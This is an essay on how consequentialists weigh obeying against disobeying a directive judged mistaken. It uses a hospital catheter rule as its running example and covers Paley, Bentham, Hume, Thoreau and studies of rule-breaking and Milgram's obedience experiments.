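# Whether to obey a directive one judges mistaken: how consequentialists weigh the total outcomes of obedience and disobedience

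## What is being compared when someone asks whether to obey?

Governments, employers and armies issue directives: laws, orders and instructions that claim authority over the people who receive them. Philosophers have argued since Socrates about what a person should do when they think a directive is mistaken. Consequentialists hold that what a person ought to do depends only on how good the outcomes are, so they compare the total outcome of obeying with the total outcome of disobeying. This comparison includes the effects of disobedience on other people's conduct, on the authority, and on the chances that anyone will fix the rule. Because of these effects, obeying can have the better total outcome even when the directive is a bad one.

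Suppose a hospital requires staff to replace every peripheral intravenous catheter, the short plastic tube that carries fluids and drugs into a vein, after 96 hours, even if nothing is wrong with it. One nurse thinks it would be better to leave each catheter in until there is a reason to remove it. Replacing a working catheter means another needle for the patient and leaves the nurse less time for everything else.

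She has a decent case. *Routine Versus Clinically Indicated Replacement of Peripheral Intravenous Catheters in Adults* (Kang, Kim and colleagues, 2026) compared the two procedures among 1,324 patients on eight wards of a hospital in Seoul. Phlebitis, an inflammation of the vein, affected 12.6% of patients whose nurses replaced catheters only when needed and 11.7% of those on the 96-hour schedule. The researchers had decided in advance to accept a difference of up to five percentage points, and the trial's margin of error stayed within that limit. Patients off the schedule also needed fewer insertions, an average of 1.77 rather than 2.16.

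But she may be wrong. Nobody in the Seoul trial got a catheter-related bloodstream infection, which is rarer and more dangerous than phlebitis, and the trial was too small to show which procedure causes more of them. Zanella, Catho and colleagues (2025), in *Dwell Time and Risk of Bloodstream Infection With Peripheral Intravenous Catheters*, examined the records of 371,061 catheters at Geneva University Hospitals and found 61 such infections. Two came from the 140,178 catheters left in for a day or two, and 49 came from the 111,631 left in for more than four days, or about one in 2,300. The data are observational, and the catheters left in longer tended to be in older patients, but the gap remained large after the researchers adjusted for age. The Geneva hospitals had dropped routine replacement in April 2018 and brought it back in October 2019.

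### The arithmetic

The shortfall, G, is how much worse the directed act is than the best alternative, leaving aside the effects of disobeying as such. Since the nurse is unsure which procedure is better, she calculates G as an expected value, multiplying the value of each possible outcome by its probability and adding the results. Suppose she is 80% confident that leaving catheters in is better, by 15 units, and sees a 20% chance that it is worse, by 10. Then G = (0.8 × 15) − (0.2 × 10) = 10. The numbers are invented, and the units can stand for anything of value as long as the scale stays the same. In this calculation she allows only for the chance that she is wrong. How far she should let the hospital's judgment replace her own, which philosophers call deference, is a separate problem.

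Disobedience also has side effects, good and bad results that come from disobeying itself rather than from the merits of the act done instead. Let S be the expected harm from these side effects and B the expected good. Perhaps there is a 30% chance that colleagues who see her skip this rule will start skipping more important ones, at a loss of 50, so S = 15. Perhaps there is also a 5% chance that her refusal gets the hospital to change the rule, a gain of 40, so B = 2.

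If obeying has value V, disobeying has value V + G − S + B. Obeying is therefore better exactly when

S − B > G.

With these numbers, S − B is 13 and G is 10. Obeying is better by 3, although the nurse still thinks the rule is poor. William Paley and Jeremy Bentham stated versions of this comparison in the eighteenth century.

If the chance of a bad example is 20% instead of 30%, S falls to 10, S − B falls to 8, and disobeying comes out ahead by 2. The tipping point is 24%, and hardly anyone on a hospital ward could tell a 20% chance of this kind from a 30% one. The result depends just as much on her confidence in her own view. If S stays at 15, disobeying comes out ahead only if she is more than 92% sure that her procedure is better. The formula will rarely settle the decision by itself, but two people who disagree can use it to find which number they disagree about.

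It also helps prevent double counting. Where an effect belongs depends on whether it would still have happened if the hospital had permitted the act. If so, it belongs in G, and otherwise it belongs in S or B. *When nurses break the rules in a patient's best interests* describes a nurse who left her ward, where she was the only trained member of staff, to rush a man with a dangerous heart rhythm into intensive care. The protocol required her to tell the staff there first, and she did not, but the team saved him. Administrators wanted to discipline her, but the hospital's director overruled them. The man's survival and the risk to the patients she left behind both belong in G, since both would have been the same under a protocol that let her go. The disciplinary fight belongs in S because it would not have happened under that protocol.

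Consequentialists disagree about whether an act's rightness depends on its expected or actual outcomes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consequentialism* gives the example of Alice, who buys a runaway teenager a bus ticket home. The bus crashes and the teenager dies. Alice acted rightly if reasonable expectations determine rightness, but wrongly if actual outcomes do, though even then nobody should blame her. The dispute makes little practical difference to someone still choosing, because she can only base her choice on what she expects.

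### More options than two

"Obeying" and "disobeying" each cover several possible actions. The nurse has at least six options. The table uses the version of the case with a 20% chance of a bad example and gives silent compliance a value of zero.

| Option | What the nurse does | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Silent compliance | Replaces catheters on schedule and keeps her doubts to herself | 0 |
| Compliance under protest | Replaces them and tells her manager she objects | 5% chance of a rule change worth 40, less 1 for friction: +1 |
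| Compliance with reform | Replaces them and takes the evidence to the infection-control committee | 25% chance of a rule change worth 40, less 3 for her time: +7 |
| Open refusal | Leaves catheters in and says so | 10 − 10 + 2 = +2 |
| Covert disobedience | Leaves them in and records them as replaced | 10, less a 15% chance of losing 80: −2 |
| Resignation | Quits, and her successor follows the schedule | The ward loses an experienced nurse: −5 |

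If she compares open refusal only with silent compliance, she should refuse. But compliance with reform is worth 7, which is 5 more than refusal. Act consequentialism judges each act by its own outcomes. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy defines it, an act is right only if it does more good than every alternative open to the agent at the time. Showing that an act is better than one alternative therefore proves very little, because either defiance or obedience can look good when compared only with a worse option, such as silence or a riot.

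Open refusal is sometimes better than reform. If the committee has already rejected the evidence twice, reform's chance of success might be 5% instead of 25%. Reform is then worth −1, and open refusal is the best option on the list.

Options between obeying and refusing exist in practice. The Washington State Nurses Association's *Protect your practice* advises nurses who object to an order to go to a supervisor, contact the risk manager or safety officer, and write down the order and their reasons for objecting. It also allows nurses to refuse a physician's order if they have evidence. The Seoul trial was similar to compliance with reform but more ambitious, because hospital staff got approval to run both procedures and measured the results. A full estimate should also include the choices each option leaves open, since a nurse who protests can still refuse later, but resigning rules out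 most of her other choices.

Covert disobedience raises a question about what counts as good, which consequentialism does not answer. Someone who cares only about pleasure and pain will object to the false record because it may mislead the next doctor, while someone who thinks false beliefs are bad in themselves will object even if no patient comes to harm.

### Merit, legitimacy and outcomes

People arguing about obedience tend to confuse whether the directive is good, whether the authority behind it is legitimate, and whether disobeying would make things better. The answers to these questions can combine in almost any way. An occupying army with no right to rule may order a town to boil its water during a cholera outbreak, and the town should obey. Protesters who sit in a road to oppose a war break a sensible traffic law passed by a legitimate government, and they may do some good by it.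 In the first version of the nurse's case, the hospital has every right to set procedures and she thinks this one is poor, but breaking it would still make matters worse.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Legal Obligation and Authority* (2003) separates the problem of what could justify a duty to obey from the problem of what could justify the law's use of force. On the traditional view, neither can be justified without the other, because a state has the right to rule only if its citizens have a duty to obey. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Obligation* describes a rival position, defended by William Edmundson and others, that citizens of a legitimate state must not interfere with its enforcement of the law but need not obey every law. Thomas Christiano objects that disobedience is itself interference. A batter who refuses to leave the plate after the umpire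 calls him out interferes with the game, even if he never touches the umpire.

A consequentialist can leave much of that dispute open, because legitimacy matters to the comparison through its effects. If people cooperate with a hospital or a government because they think it has a right to direct them, then weakening that belief does harm, and S includes that harm.

### Reasons to obey without a duty to obey

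Political obligation is a moral duty to obey the laws of one's state because they are its laws. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Obligation* (2007) explains that this duty is "content-independent", meaning that the fact that a law requires an act is a reason to do it, whatever one thinks of the act itself. Other moral reasons can outweigh the duty. Political obligation also differs from legal obligation, which is whatever the law in force requires. People living under a tyrant, for example, have many legal obligations but may have no moral duty to meet them.

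Jiménez (2025), in *Legality and Commitment*, imagines a law that requires every adult to touch their nose three times each morning. If people have a duty to obey the law as such, they have at least some reason to do this, even in private and with no penalty for forgetting. Jiménez finds that hard to believe, and uses the example against the idea that a well-run legal system gives people a reason to do whatever its laws require. A consequentialist would normally agree, because the nose-touching benefits nobody and no one would find out if a person skipped it.

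For laws with more at stake, a consequentialist can have strong reasons to comply and still deny that there is any duty to obey. Hurd (2005), in *Why You Should Be A Law-Abiding Anarchist (Except When You Shouldn't)*, argues roughly this, though she also gives weight to rights that a strict consequentialist would not. In her view, breaking a rule when the reasons on balance favor doing so matters no more than snapping a stick. She still expects to live a mostly law-abiding life, because lawmakers may know something she doesn't, people with worse judgment may copy her, and others plan around the law and get hurt when she departs from it.

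Enoch's *Reason-Giving and the Law* distinguishes ways in which one person can give another a reason. She can point out something that was already true, as when a friend mentions the bad effects of a quarrel. She can also change the facts, as when a grocer raises the price of milk and so gives her customers a reason to buy less. Requests seem to do something more, since asking a colleague to read a draft appears to create a reason just by the asking, though Enoch suggests that this too may be a special case of changing the facts. The catheter rule can give the nurse reasons in the first two ways. It is some evidence that 96 hours is a sensible limit, and it changes the facts if the night staff now assume that no catheter on the ward is older than that. A consequentialist can accept both kinds of reason without supposing that the hospital's say-so has any moral force of its own.

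A directive can even change G. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarizes an argument by the philosopher R. M. Hare that uses the example of typhus, a disease spread by lice. Where hardly anyone keeps clean, one person's delousing does little to stop the disease. Once a law gets nearly everyone to delouse, a single person who doesn't can put the whole effort at risk, so delousing is more worthwhile than it was before the law.

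Critics reply that a requirement which gives way to any slight gain in utility is not much of an obligation. That seems right, and a consequentialist can concede it. She still has a reason to obey, but its strength varies from case to case. It is harder to say how different this is from a duty. Flanigan (2020), in *Do We Have Reasons to Obey the Law?*, asks whether people have moral reasons to do what the law demands because the law demands it, which is a weaker claim than that they have an obligation. Side effects can look like such reasons, because they often have little to do with what the directive is about. Colleagues may follow a bad example whether the broken rule concerned catheters or parking. But if nobody will see, copy or rely on what she does, S is zero and the consequentialist's reason is gone, while a believer in political obligation thinks some reason is left.

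### Obeying and merely conforming

Suppose the nurse removes a catheter at hour 96 because the vein is red and sore. She has done what the rule requires, but not because of the rule. Robert Paul Wolff, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, held that to obey someone is to do what he says "because he tells you to do it." By that definition, she conformed to the rule but did not obey it. Sevel (2018), in *Obeying the Law*, argues against this definition and notes that the nineteenth-century jurist John Austin thought people could obey from any motive.

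The consequentialist nurse falls between the two. When she replaces a working catheter because S − B is greater than G, she considers the directive, but only as one fact to weigh among others. Wolff would probably say that she isn't obeying. The comparison of outcomes requires only that she knowingly do what the rule requires, since the patient gets the same needle whatever her motive. Her motive starts to matter when circumstances change. At four in the morning, with nobody watching, a colleague who follows the schedule because it is the schedule will still replace the catheter, while the nurse who follows it to set an example will have lost most of her reason to do so.

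## How did the first utilitarians weigh resistance against submission?

When Jeremy Bentham and William Paley compared obeying with disobeying, they were mostly thinking of revolt against a government. Both were utilitarians, meaning consequentialists who judge outcomes by how much happiness they contain. Bentham, who had trained as a lawyer, published *A Fragment on Government* anonymously in 1776. Paley, a clergyman, published his *Principles of Moral and Political Philosophy* in 1785. The English had executed one king in 1649 and driven out another in 1688, and writers still disagreed about when subjects may do such things.

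### The trouble with the social contract

A popular defense of the revolution of 1688 relied on a contract between king and people. The people promised to obey, the king promised to govern for their happiness, and if he broke his promise, they were free of theirs. Bentham saw that this appealed to people because they felt much more able to tell when someone had broken a promise than when a king had done so much harm that it was better to stop obeying him.

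But no one could show that the contract had ever been made. The Scottish philosopher David Hume, in *On Government* (1777), wrote that almost all governments had begun in usurpation or conquest, "without any pretence of a fair consent." Bentham asked some lawyers to show him where history recorded the contract, and they admitted it was a fiction. Paley added that people who had never lived under a government could hardly have met to vote on a constitution.

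A real contract would not have helped much either. To decide whether the king has broken a promise to govern for their happiness, the people have to work out how much harm he is doing, which is the question they hoped to avoid. A promise to govern according to law is more exact but no more helpful, because a king can use the law to oppress people or do great damage without breaking the letter of it, and he may sometimes help them by breaking it. Bentham also thought that if a single illegal act released everybody from obedience, hardly any government would last twenty years.

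Bentham also asked why promises bind at all. Suppose the people had promised to obey their king even if his rule destroyed them. Hardly anyone would think they had to keep that promise, and Bentham concluded that promises bind only because keeping them is useful. That doesn't follow, since a promise could bind for some other reason and still give way in an extreme case. His other argument is harder to answer. Even if his great-grandfather did promise to obey the king fifty years ago, that does not explain why Bentham should.

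### Paley's computation

Paley thought the social contract was dangerous as well as imaginary, because it would bind people to the constitution they had agreed to, however absurd. He replaced it with a short argument in Book VI, chapter 3. God wants people to promote human happiness, civil society promotes it, and civil society cannot survive unless the interest of the whole binds every member. So God wants people to obey the established government for as long as they cannot resist or change it "without public inconveniency", and no longer. The argument also works without God if it starts from the claim that people ought to promote happiness.

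Paley judges each case of resistance by weighing "the quantity of the danger and grievance on the one side" against "the probability and expense of redressing it on the other."

This is close to the nurse's comparison, except that her refusal does some good at once by sparing a patient a needle. Rebels gain very little until they win, so G, the shortfall, is near zero, and the test for obeying, S − B > G, becomes S > B. B is the harm that a successful revolt would end, multiplied by its chance of success. S is the harm the revolt itself is expected to cause. Suppose a king's misrule will do the country 100 units of harm, and a revolt has a 60% chance of ending it but is expected to cause 40 units of harm through deaths and destruction. Then B is 60, S is 40, and resistance is better by 20 units. If the misrule is just as bad but the chance of success is only 30%, B is 30 and resistance is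 worse by 10 units.

Paley thought resistance can be a duty, not just a permissible choice, whenever it will bring the community more good than harm. That set him against George Berkeley, who had argued in 1712 that subjects must never rebel. But Paley did not think a serious grievance was enough to justify resistance. He thought the planners of the 1688 revolution acted rightly because the mood of the nation and the strength of the parties made success likely, with little bloodshed. If resisting the same grievances had meant another civil war with a doubtful result, he thought, even friends of the country might have hesitated.

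By the same reasoning, a broken oath or an abuse of royal power does not justify resistance unless its public consequences are worse than the disturbance resistance would cause. How a government began does not matter much either. Nobody in Paley's England thought he had to settle whether the Norman Conquest was just before deciding whether to obey George III.

Paley concluded that a Frenchman may have to put up with things from his king that an Englishman need not. He reasoned that an act is a smaller grievance where the constitution allows it than where it breaks the constitution, and that people used to their sufferings are less likely to join a revolt. Suppose both kings impose a tax by decree. If the English grievance is 100 and the chance of redress is 60%, B is 60. If the French grievance is 70 and the chance is 20%, B is 14.

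Under Paley's method, a king who shoots protesters gives his subjects a stronger reason to obey him, because he makes resistance more dangerous and less likely to succeed. This seems to reward tyrants, but the method only determines what subjects should do. The king is still doing wrong, and his subjects should stop obeying him as soon as they can do so without disproportionate harm. A more practical worry is that outsiders are poor judges of how much other people will put up with. The French, for example, began a revolution four years after Paley's book came out.

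### Does readiness to rebel restrain rulers or provoke them?

Hume had discussed the same comparison in "Of Passive Obedience", first published in 1748. He agreed that people owe allegiance because government is useful, and that the duty gives way when obedience would clearly ruin the public. But he wanted resistance to be a last resort, both because civil wars are terrible and because of how rulers react to the threat of rebellion. When a people looks ready to rebel, he argued, its rulers become harsher and take violent measures they would never have considered if everyone had seemed willing to submit. He thought the ancient habit of praising people who assassinated tyrants had made the tyrants far more savage.

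This adds to S. In the example above, the rising with a 60% chance of success came out ahead by 20. If the king answers the first signs of unrest with arrests and confiscations that do 25 units of harm to the country, the rising comes out behind by 5. The people may suffer this harm even if they never revolt, because the king is reacting to their mood.

Paley thought the effect could go the other way. He wanted people to resent every breach of the constitution more than its immediate damage warranted. He believed that established ways of governing were the best protection against unlimited power, and that each unopposed breach weakened them. He also thought a ruler who expected opposition would be more careful.

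Both effects are plausible, and neither writer had more than historical anecdotes to show which is larger. It probably depends on whether the ruler can tell what would set off a revolt. If his subjects will rebel only when he cancels elections, he can keep the peace by holding them. If they look ready to rebel over anything, concessions won't make him safer, and he may as well spend the money on soldiers.

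Hume also thought that philosophers should admit there are exceptions to obedience but should not spend their time listing them, because people are already too inclined to find exceptions for themselves. He excused the British writers who had dwelt on resistance because their opponents had denied that there were any exceptions, and because British law gave nobody the power to try the king, so resistance was the only remedy if a king attacked the constitution.

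Paley was more willing to teach the subject. He wrote in his preface that people do not learn political theory during a tumult, but that the side they take may depend on what they read in quieter years. He thought he could see Rousseau's influence in the recent troubles at Geneva, and Locke's in disputes in Britain and its dependencies. Le Mahieu (2002) recounts in *Paley's Moral Philosophy* that Cambridge made Paley's own book an integral part of the curriculum, and that it shaped the political thinking of England's elite well into the nineteenth century.

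### Bentham's juncture for resistance

Bentham held that resistance becomes right when, by the best calculation a person can make, it will probably do the community less harm than submission. He called this point the "juncture for resistance" and applied the same test to free and despotic governments.

Bentham was arguing against the jurist William Blackstone, author of the influential *Commentaries on the Laws of England*. Blackstone held that nobody should let human laws contradict the law of nature, and that if a law ordered someone to commit murder, he would be bound to break it. Bentham objected that murder is killing in certain circumstances, and somebody has to decide which ones. If the law of the land defines murder, no killing it orders will count as murder. If each person decides, anyone can find that a law conflicts with nature, and Bentham noted that people had found a text of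 scripture against nearly every law they disliked. He concluded that Blackstone's doctrine pushes a man to take up arms against "any law whatever that he happens not to like."

That is partly unfair. A soldier who refuses to shoot a prisoner disobeys an order without starting a revolt. Bentham knew the difference, and wrote elsewhere in the book that if every act of disobedience were a revolt, there would be no governments anywhere. His own test also leaves the decision to the individual. But someone who believes that natural law makes a statute void can resist on that ground alone, whereas someone using Bentham's test has to consider whether resistance will work and how many people it will hurt.

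Since people's estimates differ, they may reach the juncture at different times. Bentham admitted that he knew of no signal that would show everyone at once that it had come, and said that anybody who could supply one "must be more than a prophet." Each person has only his own belief that the balance favors resistance. The lack of a common signal is a serious problem because the odds of success depend on how many people join. A thousand people might each be willing to resist if the others did, yet all stay at home because none of them knows that the others are willing.

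Bentham found one exception, which arises when a government has agreed in an explicit convention not to pass a certain kind of law, as when one state joins another on stated terms. If the government passes such a law anyway, everyone can see the breach, and it can serve as the signal for resistance that is otherwise missing. He gave the Dutch provinces and the Swiss cantons as examples of governments limited in this way.

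Seeing the signal does not by itself give someone a good reason to resist. In an earlier chapter, Bentham wrote that submitting to a single breach of the law hardly ever does more harm than resisting it. Someone who sees the breach therefore still has to weigh the harm of resisting against the harm of submitting, but can make a better guess at how many others will join in resisting.

Bentham denied that free governments have less power than despotic ones. He thought they differ in how people share power, how often rulers and subjects change places, and whether rulers must give reasons for what they do. Subjects of a free government can also publish their complaints and meet to plan their opposition, which makes a revolution easier to organize. The point at which resistance is justified may therefore come sooner in a free country, and over a smaller grievance. Paley's comparison of the Englishman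 and the Frenchman supports the same conclusion.

### Obeying punctually and censuring freely

Bentham's rule for ordinary times was simpler. Under a government of laws, he wrote, the motto of a good citizen is "To obey punctually; to censure freely." This means complying while seeking reform, the option that came out best for the nurse.

He argued that people must be free to criticize a system if anyone is to improve it. He thought that even bad criticism does little harm, because it either makes no impression or prompts the people who benefit from the institution to defend it. Others who had supported the institution on trust then learn why it deserves their support.

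He thought criticism does more harm than good only when critics stop arguing that a law is bad and start arguing that it is invalid. If the nurse tells the infection-control committee that the 96-hour rule hurts patients, the rule stays in force while the committee considers her objection, but if she tells her colleagues that the hospital had no right to make the rule, she gives them a reason to ignore it immediately.

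Bentham also worried about who would decide whether a law was valid. If judges could annul Acts of Parliament, power would pass from an assembly the people had at least some share in choosing to men the Crown appointed. He conceded in a footnote that challenging a law's validity in court can still be useful because it gets the case against the law a large and attentive audience, though he suspected that the challengers were counting on losing.

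Bentham's motto does not quite follow from his comparison of harms. Obeying while complaining works well if people can complain safely and somebody with power might listen. Bentham became less confident that those in power would listen. In 1776 he blamed the lack of legal reform on legislators' laziness, but in a note added in 1822 he said he should have blamed their corruption. Corrupt legislators have a reason to ignore criticism that might rouse lazy ones. Bentham's argument about revolt also does not rule out that, even under a fairly good government, one law might do so much harm that breaking it is better than obeying it under protest.

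### "Every man for himself"

Both writers leave the calculation to the person who is thinking of disobeying. Paley asked who should judge whether resistance would do more good than harm, and answered, "Every man for himself." Each person was to consider the good of the community, not only his own interests. Paley reasoned that a ruler and his subjects have no arbitrator above them, and that it would be absurd to leave the decision to the ruler whose conduct caused the dispute.

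Gisborne's *The Principles of Moral Philosophy Investigated* (1789) criticized Paley's general principle within four years of its publication. In 1835 the Cambridge geologist Adam Sedgwick attacked Paley's "every man for himself" answer as loose and mischievous, although he thought utility was a safer guide in politics than in private morals.

Paley anticipated the objection and replied that every rule that binds the conscience depends on private judgment when someone applies it. People who believe in a social contract must judge whether the king has broken it. A person who follows his priest's advice also uses his own judgment, because he chose the priest.

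This is correct, but it proves less than Paley wanted. All rules need judgment, but some need much more than others. People can check fairly easily whether they meet the rule "Rebel only if the king cancels elections". To follow "Rebel only if the total outcome will be better", they must estimate the odds of a war, the number of deaths and the quality of the next government, while they are probably angry. Paley claimed that every other rule is at least as open to error and abuse, which is hard to believe of a rule as simple as the one about elections.

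The danger of a mistaken estimate depends on how many people it takes to act. Someone who badly overestimates the chances of a revolution will usually attract no followers. An assassin needs none, so if ten thousand people each judge for themselves, a single bad estimate can lead to a killing. Bentham made a related point in favor of free countries, arguing that where people can meet and publish, a revolution is more likely to be the work of many people and so more likely to serve the interests of many.

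Bentham also hoped that arguing would improve people's estimates. Two people who dispute whether Parliament has the right to pass a law can contradict each other forever, but if they dispute how much harm it will do, each can point to what happened in similar cases, perhaps including some the other has never heard of. Ben Dor (1997), in *Constitutional Limits and the Public Sphere*, argues that public judgment was central to Bentham's thought, and that he saw the people as setting the limits of authority together by judging what officials do. On that reading, private estimates are less dangerous because they have to withstand argument first. Bentham still expected too much when he wrote that people who clearly understand one another will soon agree. Revolts are rare and vary widely, so there may be no similar case to point to.

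### The drowning man's plank

The American writer Henry David Thoreau quoted Paley's computation in *Resistance to Civil Government* (1849) and rejected it. He wrote that Paley seemed never to have considered cases in which people must do justice "cost what it may." Thoreau argued that a man who has unjustly taken a plank from someone drowning must give it back, even though he himself will then drown. Likewise, Americans had to stop holding slaves and making war on Mexico, "though it cost them their existence as a people."

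Thoreau accepted some weighing of good against harm. If the government's worst fault were a tax on foreign goods, he wrote, he would probably not make a fuss, because every machine has some friction and the good it does may make up for it. He even thought it would be wrong to make a stir about such a fault. But he would not tolerate the enslavement of a sixth of the population or the conquest of another country.

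A consequentialist can agree with Thoreau about slavery. Suppose a country has six million people, one million of them enslaved. If ending slavery would raise each enslaved person's welfare by 50 units and lower everyone else's by 5, the total gain would be 50 million and the total loss 25 million. Thoreau complained that the merchants and farmers of Massachusetts cared more about commerce than about humanity. In these terms, they got the wrong answer because they left the million enslaved people out of the sum. Under Paley's rule, they had no excuse for this omission, provided that "the whole society" includes the slaves.

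Whether a consequentialist can accept Americans losing "their existence as a people" depends on what Thoreau meant. If he meant that the United States might break up, a consequentialist can accept the loss, since a state is valuable only for what it does for people. If he meant that everyone might die, a consequentialist would have to refuse, because the dead would include the people whom abolition was supposed to free.

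The plank is also a poor analogy for an ordinary citizen's position. The man who took it can certainly save its owner by handing it back, but a citizen of Massachusetts who defies the government may free nobody, and Paley would say that this uncertainty matters. Thoreau answered that the citizen is more involved than he thinks, because the slaveholders would be harmless without the cooperation of people in the North. Paley could have included this claim in his computation, since it is about consequences.

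In Thoreau's plank case, one man drowns whether or not the thief returns the plank, so counting lives gives a tie. A consequentialist might break it in favor of the owner, because if people could keep whatever they grabbed, every shipwreck would turn into a fight. But if the thief were a doctor with twenty patients who would die without him, and nobody would ever find out what he did, most consequentialists would have to say that he should keep the plank. Thoreau would still say that he should give it back and drown.

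Hume had already taken the consequentialist side of this dispute. He rejected the old maxim that justice must be done even if it destroys the universe, because he thought the rules of justice exist to serve society. He pointed out that the governor of a besieged town will burn its suburbs to slow the enemy down, even though they belong to innocent people. A consequentialist who finds this too harsh can count injustice as bad in itself, in addition to the suffering it causes. That makes keeping the plank harder to justify, but it will still be justified if there are enough patients. Giving injustice infinite weight would prevent this, but then the consequentialist could no longer rank enslaving a million people as worse than stealing one plank.

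## What does disobedience change beyond the act itself?

The wider effects of one person breaking one rule are harder to identify than those of a revolt. Socrates considers them in Plato's *Crito*, where he is in prison after an Athenian jury has condemned him to death. When his friend Crito brings money and a plan of escape, Socrates imagines the laws of Athens asking him whether a state can survive if individuals set aside the decisions of its courts.

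The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy finds only "a trace of utilitarian reasoning" in this question. Socrates relied mostly on other arguments, such as that living in Athens all his life amounted to agreeing to obey its laws. He also said that if escaping was wrong, he should not weigh the prospect of death. But a consequentialist has to take the question seriously, because if the escape would destroy Athens, saving one man's life could hardly justify it.

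Athens would have been in trouble if every convict had escaped, but freeing Socrates alone would not have destroyed it. Crito's plan suggests that the city had survived such escapes before. The prison keeper let Crito in partly because Crito had done him a kindness, and Crito expected to buy off the informers cheaply, so other people had probably bribed them already.

### "What if everyone did that?"

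The philosopher Richard Wasserstrom's *The Obligation to Obey the Law* (1963) distinguishes a prediction about what one person's disobedience will lead to from a claim about what would happen if everybody disobeyed. The prediction that one act will undermine the legal system is often false, since people break laws every day and the system carries on. The claim about everybody may well be true, but it does not describe an effect of the one act.

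The legal scholar Greenawalt (1985), in *The Natural Duty to Obey the Law*, gives the example of Peter, who wants to illegally discharge a substance into a river. If everyone who found it convenient did the same, it would harm the water. But Peter knows that most people will obey the law, that the river can absorb what he and a few others put in, and that he can keep his discharge secret, so his own act does no harm.

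Greenawalt thinks Peter's reasoning doesn't defeat itself just because everyone else could reason the same way. Peter believes that a person may discharge the substance if enough other people are holding back. If too few hold back, his own principle requires him to stop discharging it.

The question "What if everyone did that?" is a poor guide in some cases. If everyone were celibate, the human race would die out, but nobody thinks that makes it wrong to become a monk. And once other people have destroyed a lawn by walking on it, one more walker does no damage, although the grass might grow back if they all stayed off it.

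The answer to "What if everyone did that?" also depends on how "that" is described. Greenawalt imagines Diana, a sober driver considering exceeding a 30-mile-an-hour limit at four in the morning. Many people would die if everyone broke speed limits whenever they liked, but Diana thinks nobody would be hurt if every sober driver broke this one at that hour. Socrates could have said that very few Athenians were innocent philosophers under sentence of death, although many guilty convicts would have described themselves in similar terms.

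Greenawalt still thinks Peter acts wrongly, because he takes an advantage that people just like him are giving up. A consequentialist who thinks unfairness is bad in itself can include it in the comparison, separately from damage to the river. Greenawalt also notes that, unlike this fairness argument, arguments about bad examples and bad habits are claims about what the act itself will cause. Those effects belong in S, the expected harm from the side effects of disobedience, and estimating them takes evidence.

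### Setting a bad example

If the nurse leaves a catheter in past 96 hours, her colleagues may start breaking rules too, but only if they find out what she did and realize that it broke a rule. Their rule-breaking does harm only if the rules they break are worth keeping.

The best-known evidence comes from *The Spreading of Disorder* (Keizer, Lindenberg and Steg, 2008), which describes six field experiments in the Dutch city of Groningen. The experiments tested whether people who see that others have broken one rule become more likely to break a different one. In the first, the researchers attached flyers to bicycles in an alley with a sign prohibiting graffiti, where the walls were sometimes clean and sometimes covered in graffiti. A hidden observer counted how many owners threw the flyer on the ground or hung it on another bicycle.

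| Rule that others had kept or broken | What the observers counted | Others had kept the rule | Others had broken it |
|---|---|---|---|
| No graffiti in the alley | Littering | 33% of 77 | 69% of 77 |
| No bicycles locked to a fence | Using a forbidden entrance to avoid a 200-meter detour | 27% of 44 | 82% of 49 |
| Return your shopping cart | Littering | 30% of 60 | 58% of 60 |
| No fireworks in the weeks before New Year's Eve | Littering | 52% of 50 | 80% of 46 |
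| No graffiti on a mailbox | Stealing an envelope containing five euros | 13% of 71 | 27% of 60 |
| No litter around a mailbox | Stealing the same envelope | 13% of 71 | 25% of 72 |

These effects are large, but the experiments were small and took place in one city. The theft results are the least certain, because the test statistic that Keizer and colleagues report for the littered mailbox falls just short of the usual two-sided threshold for significance.

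Larger studies found weaker effects of disorder. Volker (2017), in *Revisiting Broken Windows*, repeated and extended the Dutch experiments with 12,528 people in 33 neighborhoods. Signs of disorder had a smaller effect than the original work suggested, and the effect varied with the neighborhood and the person. Lanfear (2017), in *Disorder in the Neighborhood*, left letters with a visible five-dollar bill near mailboxes in six Seattle neighborhoods and recorded what happened in 2,786 cases. Graffiti and trash made passersby less likely to mail the letter but no more likely to steal it. In another set of field experiments, disorder did not affect theft when the envelope contained 100 euros instead of five.

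Studies of whole neighborhoods are harder to interpret, because crime may cause disorder, or a third factor may cause both. Northeastern University (2019) announced that its researchers had debunked the "broken windows" theory, which holds that visible disorder leads people to commit more crime. Other reviewers found some support for the theory, but the studies they reviewed showed little agreement, and few could establish cause and effect. Overall, the evidence suggests that a visible violation makes small violations somewhat more common and probably has little effect on serious ones.

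Litter and graffiti differ from conscientious refusal in that nobody who sees a graffiti-covered wall supposes that the culprit weighed the arguments and would be willing to explain them. How much this difference matters depends on why rule-breaking spreads. *The Importance of Demonstratively Restoring Order* describes several explanations. People may conclude that they won't be punished, or they may assume that whatever others are doing is normal. Keizer and colleagues favor the idea that seeing a violation weakens people's wish to behave appropriately, so they act out of laziness or greed instead.

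Whether a nurse's refusal leads others to disobey depends on why disobedience spreads. If people mainly disobey when they think they can get away with it, a nurse who refuses openly and accepts her punishment should set a fairly harmless example. If they copy what seems normal, one refusal among two hundred obedient nurses won't change much. If seeing disobedience weakens their wish to behave well, her reasons matter, because colleagues who hear them will see that she is trying to behave well.

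Gächter, Molleman and Nosenzo (2025), in *Why people follow rules*, tested something closer to a directive, although their rule was deliberately pointless. Participants moved a circle across a screen while their earnings shrank, and the rule was to wait at a red light until it turned green. Between 55% and 70% waited, depending on the version, even though they were anonymous, their choice affected nobody else, and waiting cost them about half of what they could have earned. Rule-breaking spread when participants could watch other people's choices, but it remained moderate.

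### When refusal spreads

In a few experiments, people watched somebody refuse an order on what looked like moral grounds. In Stanley Milgram's *Liberating Effects of Group Pressure* (1965), an experimenter told participants to give another person what they believed were increasingly strong electric shocks. When participants worked alone, 14 of 40 refused to continue to the end. Milgram then placed each participant with two actors posing as fellow volunteers, one of whom quit at 150 volts and the other at 210. In this version, 36 of 40 participants refused.

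One person's refusal may not be enough to make others disobey. In *Replicating Milgram* (2009), Jerry Burger had a single actor quit at 90 volts and then asked the participant to take over. Of 30 participants, 63% were willing to continue past 150 volts, compared with 70% of the 40 who had seen nobody refuse, a difference small enough to be chance. The timing may also have weakened the effect, because the actor quit before the supposed victim had demanded to be let out and may have seemed merely squeamish.

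Neither experiment tested whether people who had watched a refusal became careless about other rules. But Milgram's results show that copying can be good. A refusal can encourage other objectors or set a bad example, both through imitation, and whether imitation helps or hurts depends on what people copy.

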